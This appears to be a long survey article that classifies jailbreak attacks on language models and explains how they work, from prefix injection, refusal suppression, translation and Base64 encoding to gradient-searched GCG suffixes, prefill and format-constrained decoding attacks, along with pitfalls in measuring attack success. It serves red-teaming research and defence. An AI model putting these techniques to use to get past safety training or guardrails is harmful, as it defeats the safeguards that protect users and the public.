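# Classifying jailbreak attacks on language models by input or output channel, attacker assistance and model access

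## How a language model produces a reply and where an attacker can intervene

A jailbreak is an attack that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Models trained this way run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people have broken them with role-play stories, strings of near-gibberish found by computer search, requests in rarely used languages, and changes to the settings that govern how the model picks its words. One way to classify these attacks is to ask whether they manipulate the model's input or its output, whether the attacker needs help from a person or another model, and how much access to the model they require. Understanding these questions requires some idea of how a model turns a request into a reply.

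### From scores to words

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the text so far, a neural network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit, and a higher logit marks a more plausible next token. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function known as softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, write the step in essentially this form:

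$$p(x_{n+1}=i \mid x_{1:n}) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the network.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The network computes the same logits whatever the temperature, but the probabilities change. At a temperature of 1, they are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, all four probabilities are between 0.23 and 0.27.

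A decoding method then selects the next token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which gives the same text for the same context. Most systems instead sample a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again on the longer version. If it drew "all", the context is now "So long and thanks for all", and the next token is "the" with a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Each token of a reply therefore depends on the request and on the reply's earlier tokens, including any that someone other than the model inserted.

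A chat uses the same loop, but special markers divide a single text into roles. The system role contains the operator's standing instructions, the user role contains what the person typed, and the assistant role contains the model's replies. The system prompt is inserted before the user's words without being shown to the user. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Jurafsky and Martin quote in part, was 1,700 words long and included a line about withholding information useful for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

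### Teaching a model to refuse, and filtering around it

Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining on enormous amounts of text teaches the model to predict words, and instruction tuning on examples of requests with suitable responses teaches it to follow instructions. In the last stage, preference alignment, the model trains on pairs of possible replies, one labelled as better. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a request for advice on how to embezzle money. The better reply states that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, while the other starts listing steps.

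Safety training teaches the model to refuse, or decline, harmful requests. It adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine the logits, so that the tokens of a refusal score high after a harmful request. This makes a refusal more probable, but the network may still be able to produce the answer requested.

A guardrail is a filter outside the model that checks its inputs, its outputs or both. It can block a request before the model reads it or replace a reply before the user sees it. Large developers use several layers of protection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes layers that include training the model to refuse, screening requests and replies, and checking the model's reasoning before an answer goes out.

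It can be hard to tell from outside whether a refusal came from the model or from a guardrail around it. When Zhang and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o the 520 harmful requests in a test set called AdvBench, undisguised, only 6 drew harmful content. About 94% of the responses were short, stock refusals, which the researchers attributed to a guardrail overwriting the model's output. They attributed just 25 longer refusals to the model's own training. A low rate of harmful answers may therefore reveal little about the model itself.

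### One request, five places to intervene

Suppose a travel website sends a model the question "What is the capital of France?", and the site's software needs the answer in a fixed format, with the name in a field labelled "city".

The website first builds the prompt by placing the visitor's question after a system prompt that asks for concise and correct answers. Anyone who can type into the box can change the prompt by rewording the question, translating it, or putting it inside a story. The rest of the process then runs as designed on the changed text.

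The text given to the model ordinarily ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes the reply from the first word. Some interfaces also let the caller write the opening of the reply, a practice known as prefill. If the reply already begins "The capital of France is", the model continues from there. Jurafsky and Martin show a prompt that asks whether a review is positive (P) or negative (N) and starts the assistant's answer, up to an open bracket, so that the next token is very likely to be P or N. An attacker can use prefill to replace the opening words, where a refusal would normally start.

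Next the network computes its scores, called logits. An attacker with access to the model's internals can retrain the weights or alter the activations, the intermediate values the network uses to compute the logits. Either change alters the logits, even though the visitor's question about France stays the same.

Constrained decoding enforces the required format before each token is chosen. Software sets the logit of every token that would break the format to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and softmax divides the probability among the remaining tokens. In the four-word example, ruling out "all" raises the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.59, although its logit is unchanged. The website does this to get tidy data, but whoever writes the format decides what the model cannot produce and, if the format permits only one token, what it must produce.

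Token selection is the last point where an attacker can intervene. The system would probably choose "Paris" under almost any ordinary setting, but temperature and cut-offs, such as keeping only the *k* highest-scoring tokens, determine how often it chooses a less likely token. The system adds the chosen token to the context and runs the network again until the reply is complete. An output guardrail, if there is one, then checks the reply.

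Which of these five points someone can reach depends on their access to the model. The visitor to the website can change only the prompt. The website's developers, who pay for access through a programming interface, can often set the temperature and the format too. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can reach all five.

### What counts as a jailbreak

If a jailbreak is defined by its result, harmful content from a model trained to refuse it, the attacker can intervene at any of the five points. Several researchers use the word roughly this way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, count changes to a harmful prompt and changes to the system's configuration, including how it decodes. They exclude attacks on the weights, but only because these need a different experimental set-up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*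 applies the term more broadly, to any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, uses a much narrower definition. Its document *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026) defines a jailbreak as a "user-authored, inference-time prompt" meant to get around safety constraints. "Inference-time" means while the model is in use, as opposed to during training. The definition excludes attacks that leave the request alone and change the temperature, the opening of the reply or the output format, even if the model then gives a full harmful answer. This restriction is reasonable for a benchmark, which has to sort test prompts consistently and run them against systems whose internals are hidden, but it is too narrow for a classification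 meant to cover every place an attacker can intervene.

The MLCommons document is more useful for its distinction between hazards and attacks. A hazard is a potential source of harm, described by the kind of content or outcome, such as a privacy violation or help with violence. An attack is the method that induces it. Maple and colleagues treat the two as independent, since one encoding trick can induce many hazards and many tricks can induce the same one. If a model gives out private data, we still don't know whether the attacker disguised the question or wrote the first line of the answer, and those attacks need different fixes. Input or output channel, attacker assistance and model access all describe attacks rather than hazards.

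### Measuring success

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. For $n$ requests with up to $K$ attempts at each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

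$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

where $y_{it}$ is the answer to request $q_i$ on attempt $t$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge calls it a success. A request counts once, however many of its attempts succeed. Both subscripts can move the result a great deal.

Take some invented numbers. An attacker tries 100 harmful requests once each. The model refuses 60, gives rambling or irrelevant answers to 30, and gives real help with 10. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases reports an ASR of 40%, and a judge that looks for usable harmful content reports 10%. Now allow ten attempts per request, and assume that every request has the same chance on every independent try. The chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, which gives:

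| | One attempt | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge checks for refusal phrases | 40% | 99% |
| Judge checks for usable harmful content | 10% | 65% |

The attack and the model are the same in all four cells. However, the figures depend heavily on the assumption that every request is equally likely to succeed. If ten of the hundred requests always succeed and the other ninety never do, the success rate under the stricter judge stays at 10% regardless of the number of attempts.

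Real gaps between judges can be wider than the invented one. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, with 50 requests on each of three models. The ASR was 96.0% when measured by matching refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. A single judge's results can also change with the prompt it is shown. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, had one judging model score the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the attacker's rewritten prompt. The two ASRs differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

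If $\alpha$ is the true success rate on single attempts, the expected ASR is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$, where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In the invented case, the phrase-matching judge catches all 10 real successes and wrongly counts 30 of the 90 failures, so the measured ASR is 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that these error rates can differ between models, so the same judge can give two equally safe models different scores.

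They also show how a difference in the number of attempts can distort a comparison. An earlier study reported an ASR of 89% for an attack that varies the decoding settings, against 31% for a well-known attack that searches for a suffix to add to the prompt. But the first figure came from picking the best of 392 sampled answers per request, and the second from a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures do not show which attack is stronger.

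Asking repeatedly can produce harmful answers even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. With one answer per request, the ASR was zero under every judge they used. With 100 answers per request, at a common default temperature, the stricter language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal check by hand found one for about 42%. This fits the view that safety training makes harmful answers rare but not impossible, though the researchers acknowledge that some of the rise may come from incoherent text that the judge misclassified as a success.

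*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as successful only if it works repeatedly, and warns that the attack success rate can then fall sharply because one-off successes are excluded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In July 2026, the estimated cost was $58 for an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. The testers found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. These figures assume the attacker uses FAR.AI's toolkit, and a more skilled attacker could probably spend less.

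## The classification and its three dimensions

The questions about channel, assistance and access come from two tables of known attacks. The first is in a paper about a defence against jailbreaks. The second is in a later paper about a new kind of attack, and is adapted from the first to include that attack.

### Twelve attacks in five families

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks a model's activations for signs of a jailbreak prompt. When it finds them, it adjusts the activations so that the model gives a safe answer. As background, they sorted 12 attacks into five families.

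Manually designed attacks are prompts that people write themselves. The only entry in this category is IJP (in-the-wild jailbreak prompts), a collection of prompts that users shared on social media.

Optimization-based attacks search automatically for text that makes the model comply. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) looks for a suffix to add to the harmful request, guided by the model's gradients, which measure how small changes would affect its scores. Simple Adaptive Attacks (SAA) combines a hand-written prompt template with a random search for the suffix.

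Template-based attacks put the request inside a longer prompt and keep improving that prompt. MasterKey trains a language model to write such prompts, LLM-Fuzzer uses one to vary human-written templates, and AutoDAN generates new versions with a genetic algorithm. PAIR and TAP use one language model, the attacker, against another, the target.

Linguistics-based attacks hide the intent of a request behind harmless-looking language. DrAttack splits the request into pieces and reassembles it in a new context, while Puzzler gives the target model only clues to what the attacker wants. Encoding-based attacks rewrite the request in a form that safety training may not cover well. The Zulu attack translates it into languages that models handle less well, and the Base64 attack writes it in a standard encoding of letters, digits and a few symbols.

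The table also has columns for extra assistance, white-box access, black-box use and the approximate number of queries to the target. The number of queries ranges from about 10 for DrAttack to about 10,000 for SAA. The table has no column for the channel, which would have had the same entry in every row because *JBShield* defines jailbreaks as attacks that modify harmful inputs to create prompts.

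The family names are convenient, but they are based on different criteria. "Manually designed" describes who wrote the prompt, "optimization-based" describes how someone found it, and "encoding-based" describes what it looks like. An attack can therefore fit more than one family. AutoDAN, for example, runs an optimization algorithm but counts as template-based. Assistance and access are easier to compare across attacks because each column applies the same criterion to every row.

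### A sixth family and a new column

The later paper, *Output Constraints as Attack Surface* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is about structured output, the feature that forces a reply into a fixed format, like the travel website's "city" field. Its lead author is Shuoming Zhang, not the Shenyi Zhang who led *JBShield*. The first version, from March 2025, kept the five families, added a sixth for output-based attacks, and added a column that marks each attack as input or output.

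That version listed 17 attacks. The version published in November 2026 at CCS, a computer security conference, lists 18. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues replaced one of their own attacks, ChainEnumAttack, with another, DictAttack, and added JailMine, which other researchers developed.

Thirteen of the 18 attacks are input attacks. Twelve of these come from *JBShield*. The other, StructTransform, recasts harmful prompts in formats such as SQL and JSON, or in new syntaxes that a language model makes up (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, *StructTransform*, 2026). The remaining five are output attacks. EnDec and JailMine change the target model's logits directly. APT uses format rules to block refusals step by step. EnumAttack hides the harmful request in the required output format, and DictAttack splits it between the prompt and the format.

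The published table contains the following entries. "LLM" stands for large language model, and a dash means that the table gives no query count.

| Family | Attack | Assistance | Access | Queries to the target | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manually designed | IJP | Human | Black-box | – | Input |
| Optimization-based | GCG | None | White-box | about 2,000 | Input |
| Optimization-based | SAA | None | White-box | about 10,000 | Input |
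| Template-based | MasterKey | LLM | Black-box | about 200 | Input |
| Template-based | LLM-Fuzzer | LLM | Black-box | about 500 | Input |
| Template-based | AutoDAN | LLM | White-box | about 200 | Input |
| Template-based | PAIR | LLM | Black-box | about 20 | Input |
| Template-based | TAP | LLM | Black-box | about 20 | Input |
| Template-based | StructTransform | LLM | Black-box | about 3 | Input |
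| Linguistics-based | DrAttack | LLM | Black-box | about 10 | Input |
| Linguistics-based | Puzzler | LLM | Black-box | – | Input |
| Encoding-based | Zulu | None | Black-box | – | Input |
| Encoding-based | Base64 | None | Black-box | – | Input |
| Output-based | EnDec | None | White-box | – | Output |
| Output-based | JailMine | None | White-box | grows with output length | Output |
| Output-based | APT | LLM | Black-box | grows with output length | Output |
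| Output-based | EnumAttack | None | Black-box | about 1 | Output |
| Output-based | DictAttack | LLM | Black-box | about 1 | Output |

GCG, for example, is an input attack because it produces text that the attacker adds to the request. A search algorithm finds this text without help from a person or another model. The search uses gradients, so it needs white-box access, and it takes about 2,000 queries.

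EnDec has the same entries as GCG for assistance and access, but it needs white-box access so that the attacker can change the target's logits. Changing the logits makes it an output attack. Both attacks are meant to produce a reply that opens with a word like "Sure". GCG finds a prompt that makes that word likely, whereas EnDec forces the word even if the model would otherwise have produced a different one.

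### Input or output

As GCG and EnDec show, the channel depends on what the attacker changes. The opening the attacker hopes for can be the same in both cases. A compact version of the formula that Shuoming Zhang and colleagues give for constrained decoding helps to locate the change. Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is the text so far, $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the mask $m$ is 1 for each token that the format permits and 0 for each one it forbids:

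$$z = f(x), \qquad \hat{z}_i = z_i + \log m_i$$

Since $\log 1$ is zero and $\log 0$ counts as minus infinity, permitted tokens keep their logits and forbidden ones drop out.

An input attack changes the prompt, which is part of $x$, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. The model may comply with the new prompt or refuse it. An output attack changes a later step. EnDec alters $z$, and EnumAttack determines $m$. Changing the temperature alters how the system picks a token from the scores but leaves $z$ and $m$ as they are.

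Prefill belongs with the output attacks because the attacker's words fix part of the reply. It fits the formula less neatly, since those words also become part of $x$.

StructTransform and EnumAttack both involve a format, so asking whether an attack involves one isn't enough to classify it. In StructTransform, the SQL or JSON is part of the prompt. The model processes it like any other text and can still refuse. In EnumAttack, software enforces the format, so the model cannot produce a token that breaks it.

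Some attacks use both channels. DictAttack works only when a particular prompt is combined with a particular output format. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues classify it as an output attack, which suggests the rule that any attack that needs some control over the output is an output attack, even if the attacker also changes the prompt. This rule is simple to apply, but it obscures the prompt's role.

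### Data plane and control plane

The structured-output paper mostly describes this distinction with the terms "data plane" and "control plane". They come from computer networking, where the control plane chooses the routes for traffic and the data plane moves the traffic along them. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues use "data plane" for the prompt and "control plane" for the format rules that a service enforces while the model writes. Their table lists attacks through the data plane as input attacks and attacks through the control plane as output attacks.

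The format rules count as output manipulation because they act on the reply, but a developer sends them to the service with the prompt, before the model writes anything. A guardrail that checks incoming requests could therefore check the rules too, if it were built to do so.

The person who supplies the rules may also be different from the person who types the prompt. The project page of Shuoming Zhang and colleagues includes, among its examples of possible attackers, a malicious tool that an AI agent connects to and a compromised system behind the agent. In such a case, the user could ask an innocent question without knowing that the format contained anything harmful.

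"Output" also covers more than "control plane", at least if the control plane means format rules. EnDec and JailMine change logits inside a model whose internals the attacker can access, without using format rules. The first version of the paper lists EnDec as an output-based attack and suggests that an attacker could get a similar effect indirectly through a grammar, which is a formal set of format rules. The published version names the whole family "constrained decoding attacks". That name suits APT, EnumAttack and DictAttack, but it fits direct changes to logits poorly and would be odd for a change of temperature, so "output manipulation" is the better general term.

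The two planes also interact during generation. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues describe their attacks as a "control-to-semantic pipeline", in which the format rules first force the model to produce certain words and the model then continues from them, much as it would from a prefilled opening. The rules only need to force enough of the reply for the model to supply the rest of the harmful answer.

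### Assistance

Attacker assistance means help that an attack uses beyond the target model and the researchers' design work, which every attack in the table involves. The entry is "human" if people write the prompts, as with IJP. It is "LLM" if the attack uses a language model other than the target, and "none" if an algorithm or a fixed procedure is enough.

The helper model can do different jobs, such as writing prompts in PAIR or evaluating text in APT to identify which refusals the attack should block. Such an evaluator counts as assistance because its results guide the attack. A judge that researchers use afterwards to calculate the attack success rate doesn't count, since the attack would run the same way without it.

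An attacker can also get help before the attack begins. DictAttack uses a language model to prepare harmless-looking material, and Shuoming Zhang and colleagues stress that this happens offline, with no feedback from the target. They still classify this assistance as "LLM", which seems right because the attacker does need a second model. But that label makes DictAttack look more like PAIR than it is, since PAIR needs the helper model throughout its exchange with the target.

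The March 2025 table listed an "eval LLM" for APT and a "weak LLM" for ChainEnumAttack, which takes part of an answer from an easily broken model and forces it on a better protected one. The published table lists only "LLM" for both.

The line between "human" and "none" is less clear. SAA starts from a hand-written template, yet both papers list its assistance as "none". The entries make sense if "human" means that people do the main work of the attack, but neither paper gives a threshold.

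### Access

The access dimension classifies attacks by what the attacker must be able to see or change to create them. An attack is white-box if it needs the target's internals, such as its weights, gradients or activations, and black-box if inputs and outputs are enough. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues classify their own attacks as black-box because their attacker uses a public programming interface and has no access to weights, gradients or internal representations.

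NIST (2025), the US standards agency, bases its definitions on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's full architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them and can only query the system, while a grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between. These definitions cover machine learning in general, including image classifiers and malware detectors. A classification of jailbreaks also has to consider what the attacker can alter, because EnDec works by changing logits as well as reading them.

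Access to logits or token probabilities is hard to classify because some services reveal them without revealing anything else about the model. NIST counts attacks that use such scores as black-box. The structured-output paper marks SAA and AutoDAN as white-box, although *JBShield* had earlier listed log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) as the access they need. "Grey-box" would describe them better than either label, but the structured-output paper's table has no such value.

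An attacker can also create an attack on one model and use it on another. NIST describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, builds a white-box attack on it and transfers the attack to the target. *JBShield* notes that GCG suffixes can transfer this way. The later table's white-box label for GCG describes the access needed to find a suffix, but someone who already has one may need only a chat window.

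Some black-box attacks require more access than an ordinary user has. EnumAttack is black-box because the attacker never sees inside the model, but the attacker must be able to set the output format, which a visitor to the travel website can't do. The table has no column for this control over decoding, so EnumAttack has the same access entry as Base64, which needs only a text box.

### What the new column was meant to show

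Shuoming Zhang and colleagues turned to the output side after GPT-4o refused nearly all of their undisguised requests. They took this as a sign that developers were already defending the prompt well, and they saw structured output as a little-studied way to attack. The new column supports their argument by placing every attack in *JBShield*'s list on the input side and only a handful of newer attacks on the output side. They conclude that defences designed around prompts leave a gap, because a filter that reads only the prompt can miss harmful content in the format rules.

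The table illustrates this argument but is weak evidence for it. Its first 12 attacks came from a paper that had defined jailbreaks as changes to the input, so many of them were bound to be input attacks. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues then chose which output attacks to add, and two of the five are their own. These two compare well in the table because each needs about one query, while JailMine and APT need more as the output gets longer. None of this makes the entries wrong, but the proportions in the table don't show how common each kind of attack is in the world.

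The new column also repeats information already given by the families, since every attack in the sixth family is marked "output" and every other attack is marked "input". Recording the channel separately becomes more useful when attackers combine methods. In the first version of their paper, Shuoming Zhang and colleagues suggest putting the elaborate wording of a template-based attack inside the format rules of EnumAttack, and a single family name would describe only half of that combination.

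The channel dimension also separates attacks that match on assistance and access. PAIR and APT both use a helper model and treat the target as a black box, but a developer trying to catch them would look for PAIR in the incoming prompts and would have to look for APT in the format rules.

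## Attacks that manipulate the input

An input attack doesn't prevent the model from refusing, so it works only if the new wording makes a refusal less probable than an answer. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations, which researchers still use, for why wording matters so much when the underlying request is the same.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

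Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. In prefix injection, one of the attacks they test, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful phrase. The instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the model's training text, so the model then tends to continue with an answer. In another attack, refusal suppression, the attacker sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

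The researchers tested prefix injection and refusal suppression on GPT-4 in 2023, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. Only one request got a harmful answer when sent unaltered, compared with seven under prefix injection and eight under refusal suppression. As a check, the researchers also tested altered versions of the attacks. Replacing the cheerful phrase in prefix injection with a plain greeting cut the seven to two, and reversing the style rules in refusal suppression cut the eight to zero. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the particular wording mattered, not just the presence of extra instructions.

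Prefix injection resembles prefill but is classified differently because the attacker can only ask the model to begin its response with a given opening, whereas prefill lets the attacker write that opening. The model can refuse the request, as Anthropic's Claude v1.3 did all 32 times.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it was never trained to refuse. Base64 is the clearest example. GPT-4 had learned the encoding from its training text, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, but to only 9% when just the request was. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. The more capable model was more vulnerable here, and Wei and colleagues concluded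 that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Attacks that drew on both explanations succeeded most often. Combining prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 worked on 56% of the requests with GPT-4 and 66% with Claude v1.3. The most successful combinations reached 94% and 84%, respectively.

Competing objectives fits the attacks that push a model towards agreeing: role-play prompts, the templates that PAIR and similar methods refine, and the suffixes that GCG and SAA search for. Mismatched generalization fits the attacks that put the request in an unfamiliar form, including translating it, encoding it, splitting it into pieces and recasting it as SQL or JSON. Either explanation could apply to a GCG suffix, because it pushes for agreement but is also unlike anything likely to appear in safety training.

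Neither explanation has direct proof from the models that inspired it, since Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-4 or Claude and described their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats both explanations together as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalization with compound attacks. A model may resist several techniques one at a time but fail when they are combined, because safety training never covered the combination.

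### Prompts written by hand

Ordinary users wrote the earliest jailbreaks by trial and error and posted the ones that worked. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The IJP entry in the classification is based on this collection.

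Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. They usually combined several strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions, claiming special privileges for the user or the model, and placing the conversation in an imaginary setting.

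Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on six models with questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The five best prompts had an ASR of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for more than 240 days. The averages across models are harder to interpret, partly because one of the six, Dolly, answered most of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak. Models may also never have learned to refuse many of the questions about political lobbying, the most vulnerable category, and legal opinions, the second most vulnerable.

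After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts in the study had an attack success rate (ASR) below 0.1. The ASR of the most effective prompts had fallen to 0.477 after the update, but it rose to 0.778 when the researchers changed 5% of the words and to 0.857 when they changed 10%. OpenAI seems to have blocked particular wordings more successfully than the methods behind them.

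Anthropic may have taken a broader approach with Claude v1.3. In tests by Wei and colleagues, every role-play jailbreak failed on it, including popular ones that worked on GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless request placed in the same role-play, so some of this resistance came from rejecting the format itself. It remained vulnerable to encoding and to the combined attacks.

### Requests split up or hinted at

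A hand-written jailbreak usually contains the harmful request in full, surrounded by a story or a set of rules. DrAttack and Puzzler, the two linguistics-based attacks in the classification, avoid stating the request in full.

*DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that the separate phrases of a harmful request often look harmless. The attack uses GPT-4 to analyse the grammar of the request and split it into phrases. The prompt lists these phrases separately, alongside an example in which a harmless request is split the same way, reassembled and answered. The target model follows the example and reassembles the harmful request itself as it answers. A search for synonyms improves the result a little, but most of the effect comes from the splitting and reassembly.

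On two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, the researchers could compare the probability of the first five tokens of a refusal for whole requests and for requests split into fragments. The probability was much lower for the split requests. This supports mismatched generalization, since the models could still recover the meaning but were less likely to begin a refusal. However, the attack also worked better when the harmless example opened with an agreeing phrase, which looks more like competing objectives.

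DrAttack's success rate varied widely between models. According to human reviewers, it was 80% on GPT-4, 26% on Claude 2 and 37% on the smaller Llama 2 model. With a GPT model as the judge, the rates were 63%, 27% and 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the differences between human and automatic ratings partly to disclaimers at the end of harmful answers, which affected the automatic judge.

Puzzler goes further and leaves out the request. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Play Guessing Game with LLM*, had helper models convert each harmful request into a set of clues, none of which was enough on its own to reveal the aim. They got the clues by first asking how someone might prevent the harm. The target model then had to infer the aim from the clues and write the plan.

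The attack succeeded on an average of 96.6% of requests to four closed models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, but on only 17.0% of requests to two Llama 2 models. The 96.6% figure depends on a loose standard, because Chang and colleagues counted any answer with potentially negative, immoral or illegal content as a success. In a separate check, about 86% to 90% of the closed models' answers addressed the original request.

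Llama 2 probably blocked Puzzler without recognizing the trick. When the researchers gave the smaller Llama 2 model their questions about preventing harm, it answered only 20% of them. They concluded that Llama 2 was reacting to sensitive words regardless of the question.

### Requests translated or encoded

Translation is the simplest way to put a request in a form that safety training may have missed. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) translated the AdvBench requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers nearly half the time when the attacker used a single one of these languages, compared with less than 1% for the English originals. When the attacker could try several of them on each request, at least one worked for about 79% of requests.

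GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English without answering it. Such replies helped inflate the phrase-matching score when Nguyen and colleagues later tested the attack.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translating a single message had become mostly ineffective. Conversations over several turns still worked in 60.0% to 78.2% of attempts in Afrikaans and 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili, depending on the model. The same conversations in English worked in 52.7% to 83.6% of attempts, so most of the effect seems to come from spreading the request over several turns rather than from the language. The paper tested small models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old by then.

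Translation quality also mattered. When human translators replaced Google Translate, success in isiZulu (another name for Zulu) roughly quadrupled, while in isiXhosa it rose by only 12%. A failed attack in a rarely used language may therefore mean that the model refused or that the translation was poor.

Encodings raise a similar problem, because the model has to be able to read them. Wei and colleagues also tried ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. GPT-4's replies were unclear or garbled 62% of the time, and Claude v1.3's were 91% of the time. They expected later models to read such ciphers reliably, which would increase the number of encodings that attackers could use and developers would have to defend against.

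Experts still use encodings. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards for Anthropic's bug bounty or for the British and American government AI institutes. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers to disguise both the request and the reply. Some of these are simple, while others combine the cipher with several other strategies.

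### Strings found by search

The attacks so far use text that a person could read or decode. GCG and SAA instead search for a suffix that need not mean anything. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed GCG to find a suffix that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its reply by agreeing.

It would be impractical to search for a suffix that produces one exact harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers. An agreeing opening is short and much the same for every request. Once the model has written one, it will probably continue with the answer, for the reasons behind prefix injection. If $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt including the suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1},\dots,x^{\star}_{n+H}$ are the $H$ tokens of the desired opening, GCG tries to minimize the loss

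$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{H} p\left(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1},\dots,x^{\star}_{n+i-1}\right)$$

The probability of the whole opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.04 and the loss is 3.2. If a different suffix raises the first token's probability to 0.4, the opening's probability rises to 0.16 and the loss falls to 1.8.

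The opening both agrees to the request and restates it. If it only agreed, the search could find a suffix that changes the subject, and the model might then agree to something harmless.

Finding the best suffix is difficult because there is no halfway point between two tokens. GCG starts with a placeholder suffix, 20 tokens long in the experiments. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements at each position would lower the loss most. These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore picks 512 of the promising replacements at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and keeps the one with the lowest loss as the start of the next step.

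The experiments ran for 500 steps and so tested about 256,000 suffixes. The classification's figure of about 2,000 queries must be a count of something else or be based on a much shorter run.

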